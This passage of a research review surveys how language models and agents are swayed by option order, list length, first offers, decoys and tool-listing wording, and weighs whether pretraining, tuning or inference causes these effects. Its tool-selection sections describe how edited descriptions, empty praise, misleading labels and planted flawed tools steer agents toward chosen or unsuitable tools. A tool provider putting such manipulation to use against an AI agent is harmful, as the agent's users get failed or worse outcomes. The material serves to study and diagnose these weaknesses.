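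The design also shows how strong each influence is. Let v be the model's preference for portfolio X over portfolio Y, in log-odds, and let b be the advantage of being option A. The log-odds of answering "A" are then:

v + b when X is option A

−v + b when Y is option A

Here v is half the difference between the two results, and b is half their sum. Position decides the choice whenever |b| is larger than |v|. The table shows two cases with an advantage of 1.4 nats, about the average for one of the models, Qwen3-14B.

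| Preference for X (v) | Log-odds of "A" when X is A | Log-odds of "A" when Y is A | Portfolios chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 5.4 | −2.6 | X both times |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 | X, then Y |

Buchanan and Foster counted how often position decided the choice in seven open models, using 1,260 mirrored pairs of each type.

| Type of menu | Average strength of preference, in nats | Pairs decided by position |
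|---|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and less risk | 6.1 | 0% |
| One has a higher return but more risk | 4.2 | 14% |
| Equal value, according to a formula fitted to the model's choices | 1.8 | 42% |

The last figure is well below 100% because the formula is only approximate, so the models still preferred one of the "equal" portfolios.

Buchanan and Foster write in their main text that position bias appears only between identical portfolios and therefore has no economic consequence. The 14% in the middle row contradicts this. Their estimates can also be used to express the bias roughly in percentage points of expected return, by dividing b by the log-odds that a model adds for each point. Being option A had the same effect as about 2.2 extra points of return for Qwen3-14B and 4.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, on menus where returns ranged from 2% to 18%. Gemma 4 31B slightly favoured option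 B, by the equivalent of 0.4 points.

Position effects are therefore most likely when the options are nearly equal, as with several tools that do the same job or the top results of a good search engine, which has already removed the clearly worse options. If the model values the options as the user does, the user loses little from each such choice, but the provider in the favoured position can gain a lot of business. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models judging other models' answers also show the strongest position bias when the answers are close in quality.

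The order of options can have little effect on exam questions, where a capable model usually has a strong reason to prefer one answer. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved the right answer to each of four positions in turn. GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by only 3.6 percentage points between its best and worst positions in English, but by 20.8 points in Chinese. Asking models to think step by step reduced the gap for most of them in English, and position had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3.2 when it reasoned at length.

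In the portfolio task, reasoning made the position bias larger in all four small models that Buchanan and Foster tested, even relative to how strongly the models responded to returns. One possible reason is that reasoning can find the right answer to an exam question, which widens the gap between the options, whereas a trade-off between risk and return has no right answer. The two tasks were also tested on different models, so confirming this would require testing one model on both.

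### What happens as the list grows

In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of 5 to 640 options with exactly one right answer. On a medical diagnosis task, GPT-5.4 was right 98.5% of the time with 5 options, 77.5% with 160 and 49% with 640. Three smaller open models scored about 9% or less with 640 options.

Some decline is unavoidable because each added wrong option may look better than the right answer. The type of option also matters, since Jev lost little accuracy when the added labels were unrelated. Extra text seems to matter less than extra options. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text changed accuracy by at most 8.5 points in either direction, but the diagnosis prompt with 160 options was more than twice that length.

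Lin and colleagues also found that the right answer's log-probability fell sharply on longer lists, while that of the strongest wrong answer stayed fairly stable. They conclude that models lose confidence in the right answer and that stronger competition is not the main cause. But competition alone could produce this pattern. Every added option lowers the log-probabilities of all the others, and the best of 159 wrong options will usually score higher than the best of four. These two effects can cancel out for the strongest wrong answer, but only the first applies to the right answer, so its log-probability falls.

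Lin and colleagues' test of position is more convincing. They kept the wrong options fixed and inserted the right one at different points in the list. Llama-3.1-8B chose the right option less often the later it appeared, and this effect was larger in longer lists. They had also recorded which wrong option the model favoured before they added the right one. The later they inserted the right option, the more often the model stayed with that wrong one.

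The table shows the percentage of the open models' answers that fell in each fifth of diagnosis lists with 160 options. The right answers were spread evenly, so a model without a position bias would choose about 20% from each fifth.

| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 69 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81 | 13 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 46 | 19 | 14 | 14 | 9 |

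These models drifted toward early options as the list grew, mainly because of the options' position rather than a preference for low numbers. When Lin and colleagues reversed the numbering so that the earliest options had the highest numbers, the drift continued. There is no matching breakdown for GPT-5.4, so it is unclear how much of its decline comes from position.

### Taking the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated a market in which AI agents represented both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received order proposals and paid for one. Across the models tested, agents took the first proposal in 60 to 100% of cases. At the low end, GPT-4.1 agents hiring contractors took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%.

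The order of search results had little effect on the stronger models' choices. When three identical businesses appeared in different orders, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the business in each position about equally often. But the same models strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive, which early stopping explains better than a preference for first place does.

Stopping early can be sensible. Suppose prices are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10 and $20, and the first offer is $14. The next offer has a 40% chance of being cheaper, and if it is, it saves $2 on average, so waiting for it is worth 80 cents if the first offer stays open. After a first offer of $11, waiting is worth only 5 cents. An agent that accepts both offers immediately ignores this difference.

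Bansal and colleagues describe their result as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, but they report only how often each proposal won, not how much worse a fast offer could be before the agents refused it. Varying the price of the first offer would measure that.

In the same market, when a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains (the value of what they wanted minus what they paid) fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose early proposals they then accepted.

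Nobody seems to have repeated the proposal test with newer models, but there are signs that early stopping persists. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on tasks where the best product was hard to find. GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort failed 50 times on the hardest set, each time stopping on page 1 of 88 and buying a product that met the requirements but was not the best.

Order also seems to matter more when an agent gathers information step by step. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), nearly all the models were more likely to adopt a wrong answer when the document supporting it came first in their search results. Order affected the final answers more when agents chose which documents to open than when they received all the evidence at the start. A test that shows a model the complete list may therefore underestimate the effect of order on an agent.

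Training may help. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller's agent that had not been trained received opening bids of $9.00 to $10.50 from three buyers and immediately pursued the highest bidder. That buyer could pay up to $25.40, but another could have paid $40.11. After training, the agent quoted all three buyers $34.99 before deciding which one to pursue.

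### What averaging over orders can repair

Averaging the log-odds from a menu and the same menu in reverse order cancels any advantage that a position or label has in both. This works even when the advantage varies between menus, as it often does. Qwen3-8B favoured option A by 0.3 nats on one set of portfolio menus and option B by about 1 nat on another, so subtracting the same correction from every result would have made some of them worse.

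Averaging shares is less exact. In the earlier example, with a preference of 0.5 nats for X and a position advantage of 1.4, the model picks X 87% of the time when X is option A and 29% when it is option B. The average is 58%, but without the position advantage it would be 62%. A larger advantage pushes the average closer to 50%, until a real preference looks like indifference. If the program always takes the most probable answer, it picks each portfolio once and the result doesn't show the preference at all.

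An average can also hide how often the order changes the answer. Suppose a model answers A to half of the questions and B to the rest, regardless of how the options are ordered. It picks each letter equally often, but the option it chooses always depends on the order. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) therefore splits a common measure of option bias into how often answers flip when the order changes and how unevenly those flips favour particular letters. A fix that only balances the letters can improve that measure without making any answer more stable.

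A program can ask a model the same question with the options in several orders and combine the answers. *PageRecall* took a majority vote over three orders, which raised accuracy from 85% to 90%, but this gain came from just two corrected answers. Lin and colleagues shuffled a list of 160 options several times and had Llama-3.1-8B choose among the winners from the different orders. They report that accuracy on a document-selection task rose from 57.5% to 76.5%, using almost six model calls per question. But when they repeated the method with five random seeds on the same model, task and list length, accuracy averaged 54.4%, below the result without shuffling. They do not explain the discrepancy, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

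They also tried splitting the list into small groups, choosing the best option from each, and repeating until one option was left. This raised accuracy to 71%, but it took 42 calls per question, and a correct answer eliminated in an early round could not be chosen later.

Reordering a list does not remove an advantage that comes from an option's wording. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* makes this point about legal questions whose right answers models can recognise from the options alone. A persuasive tool description would likewise keep its appeal in any position.

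Averaging over different orders also cannot help an agent that accepts the first offer, because the other offers have not arrived yet. The surrounding program would have to hold all offers until a deadline and then show them together. It could then shuffle them and, if the agent's choice changed with the order, treat the leading offers as tied and take the cheapest or ask the user.

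## Where do these effects come from?

Nobody has established why language models show menu effects, and different effects probably have different causes. The three main explanations are that models imitate human choices described in their training text, that they acquire the effects when developers train them to be helpful assistants, and that they infer what the writer of the menu wants.

### What each explanation predicts

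Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. In tuning, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on examples of instructions with good responses (instruction tuning) and often by rewarding responses that people rate highly (human feedback).

| Explanation | Base and tuned versions | Compared with people | If a coin toss set the menu |
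|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The base model already shows the effect | Strong and weak under the same conditions | The effect changes as much as it does in people |
| Tuning | The tuned model shows a larger effect | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Inference | No clear prediction | Similar if people make the same inference | The effect disappears |

More than one of these explanations can be true, because imitation and tuning concern where a model learned an effect, while inference concerns what it does with a menu. For example, pretraining could teach a base model that recommended products are often good, and tuning could make the model more willing to act on recommendations.

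A single experiment could test all three by giving the same menus to the base and tuned versions of one model and to a group of people, and varying who had supposedly arranged each menu. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, so the evidence comes from studies that each cover part of it.

### Before and after tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) found support for the tuning explanation in *Instructed to Bias*. They asked models to choose between two frying pans, phones, cars or properties, each with a price and a quality rating, then added a decoy. They tested every order of the options. The table shows how many percentage points the target's share rose or fell after the decoy was added.

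| Model | Training | Target is the expensive option | Target is the cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci (GPT-3) | Base | −15 | −17 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instructions | −13 | −8 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instructions and human feedback | −2 | +8 |
| T5 | Base | +2 | −15 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | −18 | +20 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | +3 | −5 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Instructions | +24 | −3 |

Itzhak and colleagues concluded that tuning introduces or amplifies human-like biases. The table only partly supports this for decoys. A model that chooses purely by position scores −17 (a fall from a half to a third). DaVinci's scores are close to that, and it picked the last option almost every time. The rise from −15 to −2 between DaVinci and DaVinci-003 may therefore only mean that the tuned model's choices depended more on the products. Only scores above zero are evidence of an attraction effect, and each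 tuned family has at most one clearly positive score.

Flan-T5's −18 has a different cause. Without a decoy, the model chose the target, which was the expensive option, almost every time, so the target's share could hardly rise. When the decoy cost even more, the model sometimes chose the decoy instead.

GPT-4 had the largest score, +38 for expensive targets, but its base version was not available for comparison. The evidence for tuning as a source was more consistent for the study's other two biases, which are not menu effects. For example, the score for overvaluing sure outcomes rose from 0 in DaVinci to 67 in DaVinci-003.

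The comparison has other weaknesses. The experimenters read the tuned models' choices from the text those models wrote, but base models tended to continue the prompt with more questions, so for them the experimenters compared the probabilities of preset answers. A small check suggested that the difference in method had little effect. OpenAI also had not disclosed exactly how it trained its models, so the DaVinci versions may differ in more than tuning.

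*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested whether the base model or the tuning data had more influence on a model's biases. The researchers tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own original instruction set and on the other's. They ran each combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples, and scored the resulting 12 models on 32 biases.

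Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias. On average, two models' sets of scores were 12% farther apart if the models had different bases, but only 4% farther apart if they had different tuning data. Six models that other developers had built from Llama 2 and Mistral also grouped mainly by base. The researchers concluded that biases come mainly from pretraining and that tuning only modifies them. They also found that tuning does not always strengthen human-like biases. For example, it moved OLMo's preference for sure outcomes from zero to slightly negative.

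This does not overturn the 2023 result, because the earlier experiment tested whether tuning changes a model at all, while the later one tested whether it matters which instructions developers use. If both sets of instructions had strengthened a bias equally, grouping models by tuning data would not reveal the increase.

The 2025 study also did not test decoy or compromise effects. Its closest measure to a default effect was status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, and those results were erratic. On a scale from −1 to 1, three OLMo models that differed only in their random seeds scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. The original Flan-T5 scored 0.86, but three attempts to reproduce it averaged 0.19.

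Tuning had a clearer effect on moral advice. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Cheung, Maier and Lieder in which the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 favoured inaction and tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Neither bias appeared in the base version or in Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. Favouring inaction resembles keeping a default. The cause of the "no" answers is disputed, and Huang (2026) argues in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* that they do not reflect a change in moral judgment.

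Research on a model's internals suggests how pretraining and tuning could both contribute. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined the attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which carry information between parts of a text. The base model already had heads that pass on an opinion stated in the prompt. After tuning, the ten strongest of these had more than twice the effect on the answer (0.116 compared with 0.051), while the heads that retrieve the answer barely changed. Models might follow a suggestion on a menu in a similar way, though the study did not test menus.

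Tuning can also make models less sensitive to the surrounding context. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), added context lowered the performance of three base models by 13.5 to 31.9% on one dataset, but that of their tuned versions by only 4.5 to 15.3%.

### Copying people's choices

It is hard to test whether models copy people, because their training text already describes people choosing phones and cars. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, avoided this by inventing two currencies, Tenits and Tanas. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that the currencies were worth exactly the same, but that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure amount in one of the currencies and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability.

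When the sure amount was 10, the models copied the human preference in 37.5% of sessions, taking the sure amount in the preferred currency but not in the other. When it was 5, taking it halved the expected winnings, and the models copied the preference less often, but still in 17% of sessions.

In a second experiment, the models read that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This isn't evidence that people like Tenits more, since anyone would rather have 12 coins than 11 if the coins are equally valuable. Yet the models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o concluded in every session that people preferred Tenits.

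Yechiam and Tarabeih see this as copying without logic, but the result is also consistent with inference. They also wrote in the prompt that people "tend to treat them differently", and every example favoured the same currency, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the writer meant to describe a preference for Tenits.

A later experiment has a similar problem. It gave GPT-4o the abstract of one of several papers on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. GPT-4o then weighed losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains if the abstract reported strong loss aversion, and 1.04 times as heavily if it reported almost none. However, the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, so the model may have been following that instruction.

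All of these experiments tested whether a model copies people's choices when its prompt reports them. They show that it can, but not that pretraining on such reports has the same effect. A direct test would be to train two small models on the same text, but add reports of invented choices for only one of them.

A model that imitates people can show larger menu effects than people do. Suppose it has learned that 55% of people choose X when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it will choose X every time in the first case and never in the second. Imitation could therefore be consistent with the large effects in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which compared 17 models with people choosing products. Changing the order of the products shifted people's choices by 4 percentage points and nudges shifted them by 9.9,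 while some of the agents' responses exceeded 90 points.

### Why similar choices can have different causes

If models and people choose an option equally often, they may still be choosing it for different reasons. Suppose a shopper compares a premium product with a standard one, and the log-odds of choosing the premium one are:

w_q × (quality gap) − w_p × (price gap) + b

Here w_q and w_p are the weights on quality and price, and b is a fixed liking for premium products. With both weights at 1, both gaps at 2 and b at 0, the log-odds are 0 and the shopper picks the premium product half the time. A story about a special treat could raise that share to 73%, for example by halving the weight on price or by raising b to 1. These two changes produce different shares only when the price gap changes.

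| What the story changes | Premium share, price gap of 2 | Premium share, price gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on price falls to 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| Fixed liking rises to 1 | 73% | 27% |

Sun and colleagues used this approach in their experiment on standard and premium products to test a theory of human choice. In the theory, a shopper first categorises a purchase as pleasurable or practical, then adjusts the weights on price and quality accordingly. The researchers varied the premium product's price and quality separately, which let them estimate how the story changed each weight.

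The models' choices shifted as the theory predicts, but both weights moved in the predicted direction in only 26% of the combinations of model and story. If each weight had been equally likely to move either way, the figure would have been 25%. In another 12%, both weights moved in the wrong direction.

The models' behaviour matched the theory better on categorisation. The stories had the most influence on products that are not clearly luxuries or necessities. Showing the models eight examples of purchases for pleasure, instead of eight practical ones, also raised the premium share on a later question from 49% to 74%.

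The mismatch in weights is evidence that these models do not choose the way the theory says people do. If the theory is wrong about people, the mismatch is less informative about how models differ from them, and the experiment had no human participants to test the theory. A match would have been weaker evidence that the models do choose this way, because several mechanisms can produce the same choices. Decoy effects could also have more than one cause. A model could favour the target because people do so in its training text, or because the decoy makes the target easy to justify.

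### Inferring what the menu-writer wants

Models seem able to infer what a writer wants. In *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), a simple classifier trained on the internal states of six models could detect whether a user wanted recognition or a critical evaluation, even when the user had only implied it. But the models acted on this information less reliably than they represented it. An agent might likewise represent that a seller is promoting a product without accounting for that in its choice.

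If models treated text about a product as evidence, praise should make them more likely to choose it and criticism less likely. *Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested this on five open models. Each model had to find the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, so there was one right answer. Before the task, the model read a review that discussed only irrelevant features of one product, such as its packaging.

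Praising the wrong product raised its probability of being chosen by 19 percentage points, and criticising it raised the probability by 17. Which product the review was about therefore mattered far more than what the review concluded. A simple explanation is salience, meaning that a model favours an option because the prompt draws attention to it. Sensible inference cannot explain why criticism made the product more likely to be chosen.

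Reviews of the right product did not make models choose it more often, as they should have if salience alone explained the effect. But the models already gave that product a probability of about 90%, so there was little room for an increase. Adding a review is also not strictly a menu effect, though a default or a "best seller" label draws attention to an option in much the same way.

Salience cannot fully explain default effects either. In Montero-Porras and colleagues' collective-action games, the most permissive sentence repeated the default number, yet it moved the models' answers toward that number the least. When the default was 18, that sentence moved answers away from 18 on average. The models were therefore responding to the meaning or style of the sentence as well as the number in it. The researchers leave open whether the models were following an instruction, anchoring on the number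 or reproducing a pattern from their training text.

### Which explanation fits which effect

**Position effects** do not require tuning, since DaVinci, a base model, almost always chose the last option. Imitation is unlikely to explain so extreme an effect. Inference is also unlikely, because the experimenters used every order, so being last gave no information about an option's quality.

**Similarity and clone effects** depend partly on whether a model reads its options together, but that does not explain why adding an option helps one particular existing option more than the others. No study has compared these effects in base and tuned versions of the same model.

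Default effects have no single explanation. Inference is consistent with the results of the basket game that Cherep and colleagues used, but it doesn't explain why similarly worded defaults have very different effects. Tuning may make models more likely to accept defaults in general, but the status quo scores are too erratic to show this.

The attraction effect is the only one for which base and tuned models have been compared directly, and the comparison modestly supports tuning as a cause. As noted earlier, inference explains the hiring decoys poorly. Imitation remains possible, especially since the decoy effect is a textbook finding that probably appears in models' training data. An experiment with unfamiliar products and attributes would make the textbook example harder for a model to recognise, though the model could still have learned the general pattern.

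There is too little evidence on **the compromise effect** in language models to favour any explanation, but the inference explanation can be tested. If a model picks the middle rucksack because it assumes that shops stock what most hikers need, it should stop doing so when told that the three sizes were drawn at random.

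## How do agents choose between tools that do the same job?

Agents choose between tools that do the same job mainly by each tool's position in the list and its provider's description and input specification. Tool names matter less. In one experiment, when three tools differed only in name, four of five models called the first one listed in 79 to 96% of trials. Strong models usually avoid a tool whose listing shows it cannot do the job, but praise or a misleading label sometimes leads them to pick it anyway.

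If an agent keeps calling the same one of several equally good tools, its preference must come from the tools' wording, names or order, or from what the model learned about a provider in training. Experimenters can vary these one at a time. The agent may keep calling that tool even if it turns out to be slow or unreliable.

### Five services for each job

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, tested this with real services from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. They assembled ten groups of five interchangeable services, with each group covering one task, such as translation or weather forecasts. Each group had 100 requests that all five services could answer. Seven models received each request five times, with the list rotated so that every service came first once.

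The measure of bias is the distance between a model's choices and an even split:

bias = ½ Σ |P_i − 1/K|

Here K is the number of services and P_i is the share of calls that service *i* receives. If one of five services gets 60% of the calls and the others get 10% each, the bias is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, so 40% of the calls would have to move to make the split even. Blankenstein and colleagues calculated the bias once for the services and once for the five list positions, then averaged the two.

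| Model | Bias toward services | Bias toward positions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The averages are close to what a model following one fixed rule would score, even though they look moderate. A model that always called the same service would score 0.8 for services and 0 for positions, because the rotation puts that service in every position equally often. A model that always called whichever service was listed first would score 0 for services and 0.8 for positions. Either model would average 0.4.

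In most groups, a model strongly favoured either one service or certain positions, but not both. Most of the models favoured the same services, so a developer who switched models would often still send calls to the same provider.

### What makes one service the favourite

Blankenstein and colleagues name the match between a service's description and the user's request as the strongest driver of selection, though their correlations support this only modestly. The correlation between selection rate and how well the specific function's description matched the request was 0.41 for Qwen3, 0.33 for Gemini and a statistically insignificant 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini. Seven features, including the length of the description and the number of promotional words, explained 14% of the variation in GPT-4.1 mini's choices. With only 50 services, seven irrelevant features would explain about that much by chance.

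Their experiments are better evidence that descriptions matter. When they replaced the descriptions and the explanations of the inputs with random text, 45% of Gemini's calls moved to a different service. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular service in each group moved 34% of them. In some groups the swap reversed the two services' popularity, while in others it changed little. Changing the names had smaller and less predictable effects. Removing almost all meaningful text made the choices more uneven, so models do not spread their calls evenly when they have little information to distinguish the services.

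Familiarity with a tool also affects an agent's choice. Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one language-identification service. The service's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, still below the 20% it would get from an even split.

Editing a tool's description to promote it can have a much larger effect. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used tools with suitably edited descriptions more than ten times as often as tools with the original descriptions.

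### Changing one field at a time

Real services differ in many ways at once, and some may be better than others in ways their listings do not show. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* avoids this by using invented tools that differ in a single field. The researchers took the variations from a collection of 367,174 MCP tools, in which 169 tools called "send_email" had 78 different sets of inputs.

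They varied four fields: the server name, the tool name, the description and the parameter schema, which specifies the inputs that a tool accepts. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose among two, three or five tools for tasks such as sending an email or placing an order. Reasoning was off or minimal. To separate wording from position, the researchers fitted a conditional logit model, in which the probability of choosing the tool in position *i* is:

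P(i) = exp(βx_i + γ_i) / Σ exp(βx_j + γ_j)

Here x_i is 1 if the tool in position *i* has the tested version of the field and 0 if it has the alternative. The coefficient β is the advantage of the tested version in nats, and γ_i is the advantage of position *i* over the last position. This is Luce's rule with strengths that depend on wording and position.

The table counts the results for lists of three tools, excluding the few cases where the model could not produce a finite estimate. An estimate is clear if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

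| Field | Example of the two versions | Clear estimates | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server name | "email-server" or "message-server" | 19 of 29 | 17 favour the more common name |
| Tool name | "send_email" or "send_gmail" | 6 of 29 | All favour the more common name |
| Description | With or without an explanation of the inputs | 21 of 30 | All favour the explanation |
| Parameter schema | "to" or "recipient_id" | 23 of 28 | 22 favour the more common form |

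The parameter schema also had the largest effects. The median size of its clear estimates was 3.82 nats, compared with 1.48 nats for the server name. An effect of 3.82 nats multiplies the odds by about 46. Models strongly preferred tools that listed their inputs separately over tools that bundled them into one object.

Position decided many of the choices that wording did not. The figure of 79 to 96% for the first-listed tool comes from a task of creating an issue, or problem report, on the code-sharing site GitHub. When two tools for placing an order differed only in a name, all five models chose the first in at least 92% of trials. Position mattered less when two email tools differed in all four fields, as real tools often do. In the four models with precise estimates, being listed first then had an effect of 0.7 to 2.5 nats, which was smaller than the effect of the inputs' wording.

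### When a preference is a sensible guess

Part of the schema effect comes from models making a reasonable inference. Renaming the input "to" as "recipient_id" cut a tool's share to between 1 and 10%, but renaming it "receiver" left the share at 35 to 51%. This is probably because "recipient_id" suggests an account number, and the user had supplied an email address. When the researchers added the same explanation to both inputs, the original tool's share fell from at least 90% to between 50 and 60%, so the name mattered only when it was the best clue to what the tool needed.

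The format of the user's request also affects the choice. Some tools took a code repository's owner and name as two inputs, and others took them as one combined path. All five models favoured two inputs when the user gave the details separately. This preference weakened in every model when the user gave a combined path, and in Qwen it reversed, from 6.05 nats in favour of two inputs to 1.01 nats in favour of one.

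When tools work equally well, agents choose between them based on how well each appears to fit the request. So if agents rarely call a provider's tool, the provider may only need to explain the tool's inputs better.

### A fuller description helps most when it is rare

Most of these results describe how a tool's own wording affects its chances of being chosen. The email task also produced a menu effect in the strict sense, because how much a fuller description helped a tool depended on the other tools' descriptions. The researchers compared lists in which one of three tools had the fuller description with lists in which two did. If a fuller description always added the same strength, β would be the same in both kinds of list.

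For Gemini, β (the log-odds of choosing a detailed tool over a brief one) was 3.50 when one of the three tools had the fuller description and −1.83 when two did. Ignoring position, these estimates imply that Gemini would choose a single detailed tool over two brief ones 94% of the time, and a single brief tool over two detailed ones 76% of the time. Replacing a brief tool with a detailed one therefore reversed the odds between the other two tools. Their log-odds shifted by more than 5 nats, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) because IIA requires no shift.

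Gemini seems to have picked whichever tool stood out. GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro also favoured the fuller description when only one tool had it, but they had no clear preference when two did. Standing out does not explain every result, because the more common server name tended to help more when most of the tools had it. The published breakdown covers only one task.

### Praise and checkable claims

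In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested praise with no checkable information, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". Two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, had to call one of two tools with the same basic description, and every pair appeared in both orders. The table shows how many percentage points each addition gained for a tool. The nano figures cover 11 applications, such as web search and email, and the mini figures cover three.

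| Text added to the description | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative | +31 | +39 |
| Popularity with developers | +18 | +16 |
| Endorsement by experts | +7 | +24 |
| Promise of happy users | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | +44 | +43 |
| Checkable specification | +28 | +40 |

A specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped a tool about as much as one superlative and no more than all four kinds of praise together. Agents could reasonably give the specification little weight, because the requests did not ask for a particular resolution and the rival tool might have had the same one. Giving empty praise as much weight is harder to justify.

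Wang then repeated the test once on three applications held back for this purpose. The combined praise still gained 35 points with nano and 31 with mini, but no single kind had a statistically significant effect. The test was too small to settle whether single kinds work, because the smallest effect it could reliably detect ranged from 16 to 26 points. The results also remain provisional until independent raters confirm that the praise contains no factual claims.

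Blankenstein and colleagues, by contrast, found no reliable link between promotional words and selection among their 50 real services. This is weak evidence against Wang's result, because the services differed in many other ways that could hide any effect of promotional words.

### The favoured place can change

When the two listings were identical, both models in Wang's experiment chose the first one roughly 86% of the time. In an earlier exploratory experiment by Wang, other OpenAI models and DeepSeek-V3 also favoured the first of two neutral listings, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it only 21% of the time.

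Claude's preference for the tool listed second reversed in the MCP experiment, where the same model always chose the first of two order-placing tools unless their inputs differed. The two experiments used different tasks and tool names, and Wang required the model to call a tool, while the MCP researchers let the model decide whether to call one. Any of these differences might explain the reversal.

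A model's position bias can also reverse within a single experiment. Nano favoured the first of two identical listings, but when one tool's listing included praise and a numerical limit too small for the task, it strongly favoured whichever tool came second. As with the portfolio menus, a single correction for position would not work in every case.

### Choosing a tool that cannot do the job

A preference among equal tools may not harm the user, but choosing a tool that cannot do the job makes the task fail. Models are much better at avoiding this failure when the difference between the tools is plain. In the MCP experiment, one of two email tools had an extra field for copying in another person. When the user asked to copy someone in, all five models chose the tool with that field every time, even when it was listed second.

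A misleading label weakened this ability. When the tool with the extra field also had a main input named "recipient_id", GPT-5.4 mini, Claude and DeepSeek chose it in only 53 to 67% of trials. In the rest, they chose a tool that could not send the copy. The preference for familiar labels, which is harmless when the tools are equivalent, led to the wrong choice in these trials.

Praise has a similar effect when suitability depends on a number. Neither of Wang's models ever picked a praised tool that covered the wrong region or language. But when the praised tool's limit was too small, praise raised nano's rate of picking it from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. The worst case for nano was a 300-megabyte file, with one tool limited to 5 megabytes and the other to 2 gigabytes. Nano picked the 5-megabyte tool in 50% of trials without praise and 80% with it. It did better when the request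 and the limits used the same unit and were far apart. For an email to 120 people, it picked a praised tool limited to three recipients 20% of the time.

Presenting each tool's capabilities and limits in separate fields made nano less susceptible to praise. When the weaker tool was praised, nano picked the capable one in 49% of trials with the limits in ordinary sentences and 75% with them in fields. Without the praise, the figures were 84% and 88%, so nano could usually compare the numbers when it wasn't distracted. For mini, only removing the praise helped.

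### Planted tools

In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) looked for specific errors by adding flawed copies of real tools to an agent's list. They made six kinds of copy, chose which kinds to include in each of 120 tasks, and gave the tasks to eight models. For each kind, the table shows the percentage of tasks containing it in which models called it at least once. The figures for the six larger models, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, are averaged.

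| Flaw in the planted tool | Six larger models | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated claims of ability | 21.6 | 19.7 | 28.4 |
| Undisclosed need for a login | 9.4 | 20.9 | 18.1 |
| Fixed to one special case | 2.7 | 10.6 | 2.4 |
| Returns stored, outdated data | 2.1 | 14.4 | 11.7 |
| Marked with an old date | 0.9 | 25.5 | 16.7 |
| Requires a key the agent lacks | 0.8 | 24.5 | 29.2 |

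The larger models almost never called a tool that asked for a key they did not have, while the two small models did so in about a quarter of cases. The only flawed tools that the larger models often chose were those with inflated claims. GPT-4.1 raised that average by choosing them 58% of the time, while the other five larger models averaged about 14%.

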